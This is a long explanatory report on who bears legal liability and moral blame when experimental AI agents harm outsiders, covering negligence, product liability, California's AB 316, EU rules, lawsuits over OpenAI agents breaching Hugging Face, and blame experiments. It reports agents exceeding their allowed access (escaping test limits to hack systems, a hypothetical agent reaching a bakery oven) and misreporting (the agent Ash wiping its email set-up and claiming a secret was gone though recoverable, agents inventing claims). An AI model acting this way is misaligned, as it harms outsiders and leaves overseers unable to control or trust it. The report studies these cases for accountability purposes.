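### What the contracts cannot settle

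A contract binds only the parties to it. The shopkeeper did not accept Anthropic's liability cap or the MIT License, so neither limits his claim, which depends on the general law. He also can't enforce the usage policy against the university group. The clause that makes OpenAI's customer an independent contractor doesn't bind outsiders either, so a court deciding an outsider's claim can look at how the two companies actually worked together.

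An indemnity therefore applies only after somebody has become liable to the outsider. In the example, a court could order the lab to pay the outsider $90,000. The outsider can demand that money from the lab at once, and the lab's claim against the experimenter is separate. If the experimenter is a student society with $3,000 in the bank, the lab can recover at most $3,000 under K.2 and bears at least $87,000 itself. The indemnity fully protects the lab only if its customer has enough money or insurance to pay.

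Liability is harder to divide when an experiment has several contracts. Suppose one lab's agent in AI Village invented a claim, a second lab's agent repeated it in an email, and the outsider sued both labs. Each lab would invoke its own contract with Sage, and Sage might have to pay both judgments. The customer contracts don't oblige either lab to contribute to the other's costs, because the labs made their promises only to Sage.

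Research partnerships often have their own agreements. M.3 allows changes to Anthropic's standard terms if both parties sign them, and the usage policy allows Anthropic to adapt its restrictions for some government customers. The standard terms would be a poor fit for a joint experiment such as Project Vend, because an ordinary customer in Andon Labs' position might have had to indemnify Anthropic for claims about a system prompt that Anthropic had helped to write. The two companies may well have signed a separate agreement and not published it, so the public terms are not a reliable guide to which of them would have had to compensate a customer who sent money to Claudius's imaginary Venmo account.

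An investigator should ask both sides for any signed agreement, its amendments and the date of each signature. Informal assurances count for much less. If a researcher at the lab told an experimenter that the lab would cover any problems, and the experimenter then accepted the standard terms, the written contract would replace that promise under M.9. A later assurance would fail under M.3 unless both parties had signed it.

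## What an injured outsider can claim, and from whom

An outsider who signed no contract has to rely on the general law. She needs a separate claim against each party from which she seeks compensation, and evidence that proves her case against the experimenter may not help her against the model developer. If she wins against several of them, other rules determine how much she can collect from each.

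The shopkeeper with the unsold cups lost only money, which is the hardest kind of loss to recover from a stranger, so an injury makes a better example. Suppose a security start-up in California tests whether an agent can break into a practice network. It rents a lab's model and buys a scaffold from a small software company. A bug in the scaffold's network filter lets the agent reach the internet, and nobody at the start-up watches it overnight. The agent gets into the controls of an oven at a bakery across town, and the oven overheats and burns the self-employed baker. Her medical bills, lost income and ruined oven come to $70,000, and a jury values her pain and suffering at $30,000.

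The baker first has to find out whose agent it was. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues to treat the owners of AI systems much as medieval English law treated the owners of dogs. Risky systems would carry digital "dog tags" that identify the owner and list what the system may do. Without a tag, she depends on her oven's logs and on someone admitting the agent was theirs.

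### Negligence, one party at a time

To win a negligence claim, the baker must prove all four conditions, starting with a duty of care, against each company separately. California's general rule, as summarised in a California Legislature analysis, makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person".

Her strongest claim is against the start-up. It ran an agent whose task was to break into computers, so it could easily have foreseen that the agent might break into a stranger's. The start-up will reply that it bought a filter to prevent that. Relying on a supplier is often reasonable, but the start-up could have checked the filter in minutes by having the agent try to open an outside web page.

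The software company never dealt with the baker, but that has been a poor defence to claims for physical injury since 1916, when a New York court held Buick liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. Another company had made the car's defective wheel, but the court found that Buick should have inspected it. By the same reasoning, the software company is responsible for its own bug, and a company that sells a complete agent may have to test the model inside it.

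The claim against the lab is harder. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk that originated with a supplier: the supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier doesn't know either, or the risk arises only when several companies' technologies interact. A negligence claim would come out differently in each case. A lab that knew its model tended to attack systems outside its instructions, and didn't warn customers, was probably careless. If the lab didn't know, the claim depends on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the tendency. If the danger arose only from combining this model with this scaffold, the lab may have done nothing wrong.

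Some lawyers doubt that foreseeability is a workable test for liability. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. That may be true of a particular error, but Hilbert's point about categories applies here too. A company that tests hacking agents can predict that one will eventually attack the wrong computer, even though nobody could have predicted the oven.

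Sources also disagree about how strictly the law treats whoever uses an agent. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in its guide to American law, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), tells businesses that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". It cites a leading restatement of American agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. Reed and colleagues write that responsibility for a machine's failure is not absolute and depends on foreseeability and precautions. They are right about negligence. Even in *Moffatt*, the tribunal based its decision on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. It also had no reason to consider whether the chatbot's supplier should pay part of the damages.

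The type of loss can matter more than who was careless. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The court held that the gas company had no duty to prevent purely financial losses to businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage. There are exceptions, some of them for careless statements, but a Californian shopkeeper left with £400 of cups would start from a weak position, unlike the baker, who has a burn and a ruined oven.

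### Product liability for the whole and for a part

In California, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Since 1969 the rule has protected bystanders as well as buyers. But it applies only to companies that supply products to others, so it probably doesn't cover the start-up, which assembled an agent for its own use.

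If the software company had sold a ready-made agent with the lab's model inside, it would be the maker of the whole product and liable for a defect in any part, including the model. In the example, it sold only the scaffold, so the scaffold and the model are both components. American courts generally hold a component maker liable if the component itself was defective, as the network filter was, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A lab whose engineers helped set up the start-up's agent could be liable on the second ground even if its model had no defect.

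Deciding whether the model is defective is difficult. A security firm may want a model that is good at hacking, so the skill is not a defect. A tendency to attack computers that the instructions place off limits is more plausibly a defect. AISI's finding that some models never attacked outsiders in its supply-chain test could help the baker show that a safer design was possible, provided such a design existed when the lab released its model.

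The lab might also argue that a model is a service or a form of speech. Dickinson Wright notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. This early ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective. The case also concerned harm to a user of a consumer product, which is quite different from harm to an outsider by an agent that a third company assembled. Keith (2026) adds in *Panel*, a report on a discussion held by the Congressional Internet Caucus, that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

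### What AB 316 bars

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants in civil cases from using the defence that the agent chose the oven by itself. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which plainly includes the lab and the start-up. It probably covers the software company too, because the law defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a scaffold that runs a model is part of such a system.

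The law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

| Argument the lab might make about the oven | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted autonomously, so the lab isn't responsible | No |
| The oven had a faulty thermostat and would have overheated that night anyway | Yes, as causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen an attack on a device outside the practice network | Yes, as foreseeability |
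| The start-up left the agent alone and the software company shipped a broken filter | Yes, as the fault of others |

The third argument can resemble the first. A lab could say that the attack was unforeseeable because the agent acted autonomously, which seems to restate the barred defence in different words. A sensible court would probably admit evidence of what the lab knew and what its tests could have revealed, but refuse to treat autonomy as an excuse in itself. No court has yet settled how to distinguish the two arguments.

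AB 316 creates no new claim, and the baker must still prove negligence or a defect. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, another law firm's commentary, fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In practice, the prohibition mainly affects how fault is divided. The companies can blame one another but can't assign any fault to the agent, so their shares, plus any share assigned to the baker, must add up to 100%.

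### Dividing $100,000 when one party is bankrupt

Suppose the jury finds the start-up 50% at fault, the lab 30% and the software company 20%. Jurors consider how careless each party was as well as how much it contributed, so these percentages needn't match the Shapley shares from a swap test. The software company is bankrupt and has no insurance, so nobody can collect its $20,000 share.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The baker collects $50,000 from the start-up and $30,000 from the lab, and bears the remaining $20,000 loss herself. Florida has used this rule for most negligence cases since 2006.

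Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the baker her entire loss, though she can't collect more than $100,000 in total. English law generally follows this rule when several wrongdoers cause the same damage. She can demand the full amount from the lab, which is probably the richest defendant, and leave it to recover what it can from the others through a claim for contribution.

Contribution determines who finally bears the shortfall. California courts divide the missing $20,000 between the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault, 50 to 30, so the start-up takes on $12,500 and the lab $7,500. The final bill is $62,500 for the start-up and $37,500 for the lab. This is fairer than letting the lab recover only the start-up's own $50,000, which would leave the lab paying $50,000 for 30% of the fault.

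California mixes the two rules. Since voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986, defendants in most injury cases have been jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as pain. The baker can recover all $70,000 of her economic losses from either solvent defendant. For the $30,000 in pain and suffering, she gets $15,000 from the start-up and $9,000 from the lab, but cannot collect the software company's $6,000 share.

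The software company's share of the economic loss is $14,000, of which the start-up absorbs $8,750 and the lab $5,250. In total, the start-up pays $35,000 + $8,750 + $15,000 = $58,750, and the lab pays $21,000 + $5,250 + $9,000 = $35,250.

| Rule | Baker recovers | Start-up finally pays | Lab finally pays | Baker's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
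| Joint and several, with the missing share divided by fault | $100,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| California's mixed rule | $94,000 | $58,750 | $35,250 | $6,000 |

If the start-up went bankrupt too, the differences would be much larger. The baker would recover $30,000 from the lab under several liability, $100,000 under joint and several liability, and $79,000 in California, which is the full economic loss plus the lab's own $9,000 share for pain. Experimenters are often small, so a lab has good reason to care which rule applies. It is a policy choice whether the baker or a lab that was 30% at fault should bear the risk of an experimenter's bankruptcy. The case for joint and several liability is that the lab chose its customers and did something wrong, whereas the baker did neither.

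Several details can change these figures. If the baker had left the factory password on her oven, the jury could assign part of the fault to her and her damages would be reduced by that share. If she won on strict product liability, the companies in the chain that supplied a single defective product would each be liable for her whole loss, including her pain, as a California appeal court held in 1997 in a case about a bicycle. An indemnity between the lab and the start-up could shift the lab's share to the start-up.

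Compulsory insurance would compensate injured outsiders when the company that owes them money is bankrupt. Keith reports that the panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for American nuclear power. Insurers would find the risk hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. One flaw in a popular model could lead to claims against thousands of customers at once.

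### The EU's new product liability rules

If the bakery and the start-up were in Lyon, the baker could turn to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

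As in California, the baker does not have to prove carelessness. She has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she has shown that it is likely. These rules would help the baker, who has only her oven's logs, while the companies hold the prompts and test results.

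| Who supplied what | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A company sells a complete agent | Liable as manufacturer for a defect in any part, including the model |
| A lab supplies the model inside | Liable as a component maker if a defect in the model made the agent defective and the agent's maker had integrated the model or agreed to its integration |
| Somebody substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | Liable as manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the change did not affect |
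| A company gives software away in the course of business | Liable as if it had charged for it |
| Volunteers publish an open-source scaffold outside any commercial activity | Not liable; a company that builds the scaffold into its product answers for the defects |

A component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the whole product or in the instructions it received from that product's maker. A lab could use this defence if its model was sound and the agent's maker had given the model access that no model should have.

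A modification is substantial if it counts as such under product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it must create or increase a hazard. An experimenter who rewrites a scaffold to remove its approval step could easily meet this test. An experimenter who only switches off an option that the scaffold builder offers probably doesn't meet it, because the builder should have considered the effect of switching it off.

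The directive has no general exemption for research. It also covers a company that makes a product for its own use, and the first use of a product in the course of business counts as putting it into service. The Lyon start-up, unlike its Californian counterpart, could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of an agent it never sold. A university group that builds an agent for a non-commercial study would probably not be liable, since the directive applies only to commercial activity. Giving the agent away doesn't by itself make the activity non-commercial, so a company that releases a free scaffold to sell hosting may well be covered.

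When several companies are liable under the directive, their liability is joint and several. Somebody else's carelessness, such as an experimenter's, doesn't reduce what the injured person can claim from them. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree by contract not to seek contribution from that company.

But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. The baker could recover her medical costs, the income she lost through her injury and, if national law allows it, compensation for pain. She couldn't recover the cost of the oven, because she used it only for work. The shopkeeper would get nothing for his unsold cups, nor would a company whose servers an agent had broken into. The directive offers very little compensation for the lies and intrusions that experimental agents have mostly produced so far.

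### The AI Act and its research exemptions

The AI Act gives companies duties that regulators enforce, but doesn't itself entitle an injured outsider to compensation. A lab that offers a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the lab must also test for that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. The provider of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring, must make logging and human oversight possible. Anyone who uses such a system professionally must assign a competent person to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties take effect in stages.

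Under the Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over information. But an agent that sells cups or thanks programmers isn't high-risk, so most of the duties that would bind the scaffold builder and the experimenter don't apply.

The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A commercial model doesn't qualify merely because a university rents it, although the agent the university builds around it might. A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but it excludes testing in real-world conditions. An experimenter who gives an agent a live mailbox would struggle to rely on this exemption. The start-up's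 case is less clear, because it meant to run a simulated test but its filter failed to contain the agent. A court would have to decide whether the exemption depends on the test's design or its actual reach.

A breach of the Act can still help an injured person indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Reed and colleagues propose dividing regulatory responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The user would remain primarily responsible, which seems right for experiments because the experimenter decides whether an agent comes into contact with the public.

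### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, has the most obvious claim against OpenAI. Dickinson Wright explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 through an intrusion bring a civil suit. Hugging Face had not sued when others did.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing, or causing access to, Hugging Face's systems without permission. It cites AB 316 to head off the defence that the agents acted alone, and calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. It asks for a court order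 against further unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but not for damages.

LASST wasn't the victim of the attack, so it has to show an injury of its own. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. The claim is plausible because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient injury for a medical association, as long as the association hadn't spent the time on the lawsuit.

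The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must prove what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI took compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. That is evidence that OpenAI knew its agents had escaped their limits once. A court would still have to decide whether knowing of that danger amounts to knowingly causing the later intrusion.

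OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). According to Dickinson Wright, the company points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that failed its safety standards. OpenAI took these steps after the attack, so they bear more on whether a court order is necessary than on whether the company broke the law in July.

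Florida's suit is older and broader. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) sued five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to Dickinson Wright, the suit relies on consumer protection law, including claims that OpenAI overstated how safe its product is. On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, from advertising ChatGPT as safe and from offering it to minors in the state. By suing Altman personally, Florida treats OpenAI's decisions as partly his responsibility. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI has answered the wider group of state suits over ChatGPT's effects on users by saying that it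 built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found.

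That answer could hurt OpenAI as much as help it. If other careful labs had the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than they were. But a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable, and American courts have long held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

None of these suits would compensate Hugging Face for its losses, but they could help it or another outsider bring a claim. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that the discovery process could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that account private.

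No court has yet ruled on whether a lab is liable to an outsider for what an autonomous agent did. LASST's case, the first public one of its kind according to CNBC, may not settle the question that matters most to the baker, which is how much a lab owes when a customer supplies the goal and another company supplies the scaffold. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the tests, so a court could rule against it without deciding that question.

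### The Hawley–Murphy bill

A federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would assign responsibility more directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, and it was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. The bill responds to the problem that existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, while a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything.

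MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable, under both criminal and civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either party.

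The start-up in the baker's case would be the operator. If the lab had published the model's scores on hacking tests, it would have trouble denying that it had reason to know of the model's abilities, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Whether the software company also counts as a developer would depend on the bill's definitions. The bill might also lead developers to run fewer tests in order to know less, although the "reason to know" standard should limit what they gain.

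In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley explains the bill with the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill's tests are less strict than that, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if its agent broke something. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help a shopkeeper who believed a false email. Its prospects are doubtful even with a sponsor from each party, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

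## Judging moral blame

A company can deserve blame without owing anybody money. The software company that disabled the approval setting may have had no legal duty to the shopkeeper, but it knew the change was dangerous and told nobody. Its customers have to decide whether to trust it again, and its managers have to decide whether to discipline anyone. Liability is a poor guide to those decisions because it also depends on facts unrelated to how badly a party behaved, such as whether the outsider suffered a burn or only lost money.

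### Control, knowledge and excuses

Porter and colleagues set three conditions for blaming a party that helped cause a harm: control, knowledge, and a failure of moral duty or ordinary care. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter reading of these conditions, based on intention, and a looser one, based on negligence. The stricter reading requires a free and voluntary choice made with actual knowledge of the relevant facts, while the looser one requires only that the party caused damage it could reasonably have foreseen.

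The start-up whose hacking agent burned the baker didn't know that its network filter was broken, so it is innocent if blame requires actual knowledge. If negligence is enough, the start-up is to blame, because it skipped a check that would have taken minutes. Negligence is the better standard for agent experiments, since hardly anyone intends the harm and requiring actual knowledge would let a party avoid blame by never testing anything.

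But the negligence version is too harsh because it equates causing the damage with having control over it. The lab helped cause the burn by supplying the model, but it couldn't have stopped an overnight run it didn't know about. It did control the model's training and the warnings it gave customers, so it should answer for those.

When several organisations share an agent, the most common excuse is that one of them relied on another. This is a good excuse if the organisation had reason to trust the other and no easy way to check. The university group had switched on an approval setting and had no reason to expect an update to disable it, although its excuse would get weaker with every day that no approval request arrived. Commercial pressure is a much worse excuse. A lab that releases a model early to beat a rival still has a choice, and outsiders bear the extra risk.

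### The experimenter chose to involve outsiders

An experimenter can usually prevent harm to outsiders by not running the experiment or by choosing a goal that doesn't involve them. Sage could have asked AI Village's agents to do kind things for people who had signed up. Anthropic, one of several labs supplying models, could have protected Rob Pike only by changing its model or cutting off a customer.

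*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* gives a more theoretical reason to start with the experimenter. Mark Burgess bases his argument on promise theory, which studies how independent parties cooperate. Its basic rule is that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf. From this he derives the "Downstream Principle", which holds that whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, because they could refuse it, check it or find a second supplier. He compares this to a game of catch, in which the thrower can't decide whether the catcher will hold on to the ball.

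With an agent, the lab's model can refuse a prompt, the wrapper around the model can reject a bad answer, and the user can choose not to run the agent. Under this principle, each acceptance moves responsibility further down the chain, until it reaches the agent's owner and user. They have usually also accepted terms that make them responsible for safe use, which leaves the supplier responsible only for serious bugs.

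By this argument, the shopkeeper, an outsider, would be responsible for his own loss, because he was even further downstream than the user and could have refused to believe the email. Burgess is right to end the chain at the user, but the reason must be that the user agreed to take part and the shopkeeper didn't. What the user knew when agreeing therefore matters too. The university group accepted a scaffold with an approval step, but it can't have accepted a danger that the software company kept from it. Burgess partly allows for this, since he thinks evidence of negligence in offering or accepting a service could shift the balance of blame.

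In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that someone who uses an AI agent to break into computers and find weaknesses can never pass *all* the responsibility to the model provider or the tool-maker. They draw on the law on people who act for others, under which someone who delegates a task remains responsible for what the delegate foreseeably does. They assume that the model has no hidden backdoor and that the tool contains no concealed malicious instructions. Their view is easier to accept than Burgess's because it allows the provider and the tool-maker to be blamed as well.

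The experimenter's best defense is that it knew too little. It didn't train the model, may not have written the scaffold, and ran the experiment to find out what the agent would do. This is a good defense against a charge of intending the harm but a weak one against a charge of negligence, because not knowing what an agent will do is a reason to keep strangers away from it. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent lies to customers can recruit people who agree to receive its messages. The results may be slightly less realistic, but the experimenter should accept that.

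The value of the research also does not settle how much blame the experimenter deserves. Binksmith could fairly defend the study of open-ended goals as important, but Sage could have learned much the same with a person approving each email. The experimenter therefore deserves the most blame when it had reason to expect this kind of harm and could easily have avoided involving outsiders, and much less when it took a sensible precaution that another party secretly undid.

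### The lab knows the model's record

An experimenter sees a fault in one agent, while a lab may see it in a thousand customers' accounts. The lab can also train the fault out of the model, which no customer can do.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a failure that may have come from training. During a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents, an agent called Ash published some of the researchers' names without their consent. One researcher exploited its apologies to get it to redact the names, then agree to delete memories, disclose a file and finally leave the server. The study suggests, but only as a hypothesis, that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. If so, the weakness came from the lab rather than from the scaffold or the owner's instructions.

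Many experts also hold the labs highly responsible for AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the responsibility of seven types of actor for 24 risks, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

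This result concerns duties to reduce risk, not blame after a harm. A fire brigade is primarily responsible for putting out fires, but it isn't to blame for every house that burns down. Similarly, a lab with a score of 5 has a great deal to do, but it is to blame only if it failed to do it. The scores for governance actors show the difference, since few people would conclude from them that a regulator was to blame for the email to Pike.

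The number also combines three things that an investigator should keep separate: how far an actor ought to lead in addressing the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm. A lab could score highly for its resources alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data won't resolve it, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. Their list of actors has no separate entry for scaffold builders. The study is good evidence that specialists expect a lot of labs, but it doesn't measure how any particular lab behaved.

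A lab can reply that it sells a general-purpose product, can't foresee every use and warned its customers that the model makes mistakes. That warning excuses the lab only to the extent that a customer could act on it. "The model may be wrong" has appeared on so many products that an experimenter learns nothing from it about sales emails. If the lab published the rate at which its model invented figures in unsupervised sales emails, the experimenter could decide to check every figure, and would have little excuse for not doing so.

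A lab's control also depends on how it distributes the model. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which anyone with the right hardware can download and run. The developer of such a model can't monitor how customers use downloaded copies or cut off their access, so nearly everything it can be blamed for happens before release. Happe and colleagues recommend that labs offer models with strong hacking abilities only through a controlled service and check who their customers are. A lab that ignores this advice puts outsiders at risk, even if no harm follows.

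The lab should bear the largest share of the blame when a fault appears in many set-ups and the lab knew about it, or would have found it through ordinary testing, but did not warn its customers.

### The scaffold builder gives the model its powers

A model produces text, and the scaffold lets that text trigger actions such as deleting email. *Agents of Chaos* describes another incident with Ash, in which someone other than the agent's owner asked it to delete a confidential email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its whole email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable.

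The study doesn't settle who was at fault. Its candidates include the person who made the request, the framework's developers and the model provider. According to the study, psychologists examine how people assign blame, philosophers examine how people should assign it, and courts need a ruling they can enforce.

There is a good case for blaming the scaffold first in this incident. The agent had a drastic tool and lacked a precise one, which is the sort of failure that better engineering can fix, according to the study. The study rates the agents' understanding at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, but some of their actions at level 4. Permissions account for much of that gap, since an agent that can't run arbitrary commands has far fewer ways to act beyond its understanding.

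However, the framework's developers may not have made the relevant choice. The study's description of its set-up includes unrestricted command access among the researchers' choices for the project. If so, the researchers were the scaffold builders for that permission as well as the experimenters, and the framework's developers could fairly object to being on the list. An investigator who skipped the decision register would probably have missed this.

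A scaffold builder also can't excuse misconduct as easily by saying that AI is unpredictable. Happe and colleagues note that scaffolds, unlike models, are typically deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same result. Testing could therefore have made the software company in the baker's case much more confident in its network filter than the lab could be in its model's behaviour. Happe and colleagues want scaffold builders to keep logs, name the model versions they tested, and test at least two models so that others can tell the scaffold's contribution from the model's. They also want a published review of what the scaffold will refuse to do, what it can't reliably prevent, and what could go wrong if somebody modifies it. An investigator can check for each of these.

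The best defence of the builder is a thought experiment in the same paper. A tool-maker gives its hacking agent the best safeguards available, so that it attacks only permitted targets. Later the user swaps in a stronger model, or the model provider upgrades the old one, and the new model gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The tool itself hasn't changed, so blaming its maker would impose a duty retroactively, for a time when the maker could neither see the danger nor prevent it. Happe and colleagues conclude that the tool-maker remains a cause and may keep some duties that go with its role, but that the grounds for blaming it are weak.

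The argument is sound, but its assumption becomes less plausible each year. Builders now know that customers will replace the model with a more capable one, even if they can't predict how it will misbehave. They could make the scaffold block untested models, or at least display a warning. A builder who advertises compatibility with "any model" has invited the swap and so has a weaker excuse. The excuse is stronger for a volunteer who publishes code and promises nothing.

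The scaffold builder deserves the most blame when the model's mistake caused harm only because the builder gave the model a power by default or allowed a safeguard to fail.

### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants. Each used scenarios in which a request leads to somebody hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

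| Version of the story | Average blame for the person | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A person asks an AI for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI asks a person for money, and the person decides to hack | 94 | about 25 |
| A person asks for money; a language model plans the hack and a separate tool carries it out | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

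Participants harshly judged a person who ordered a crime but were much more lenient toward one who set an innocent goal. This leniency seems fair for an ordinary user, but it could be too generous for an experimenter, who may have watched earlier agents pursue innocent goals by dishonest means.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, it never ran the tests. Participants judged the company about equally harshly in both. They judged the user less harshly than participants had in the original story, even though the user in the new story had also left the AI unsupervised. The difference was greater when the user had only asked for money. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

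Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when it can't be held legally at fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping call and the loss of a company's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. They then learned that the law doesn't allow fault to be assigned to an AI, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

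Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss and thought the company hadn't been directly involved. Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to.

In one of the stories, three jurors each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed, they no longer divided the blame in the same way as one another.

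| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror who scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror who moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The third juror's division is the worrying one because the company's share fell by 10 points and the victim's more than doubled when the jurors learned that the company's product couldn't be at fault. In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share. Many of those jurors had only scaled up the other shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where such scaling was possible, the victim or the user received more blame than scaling could explain. An investigator who leaves the agent out when dividing blame, as the law requires, should check who has received its share.

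### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. He argued for judging each official by what that person did, knew and was free to do, and for examining their excuses closely. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

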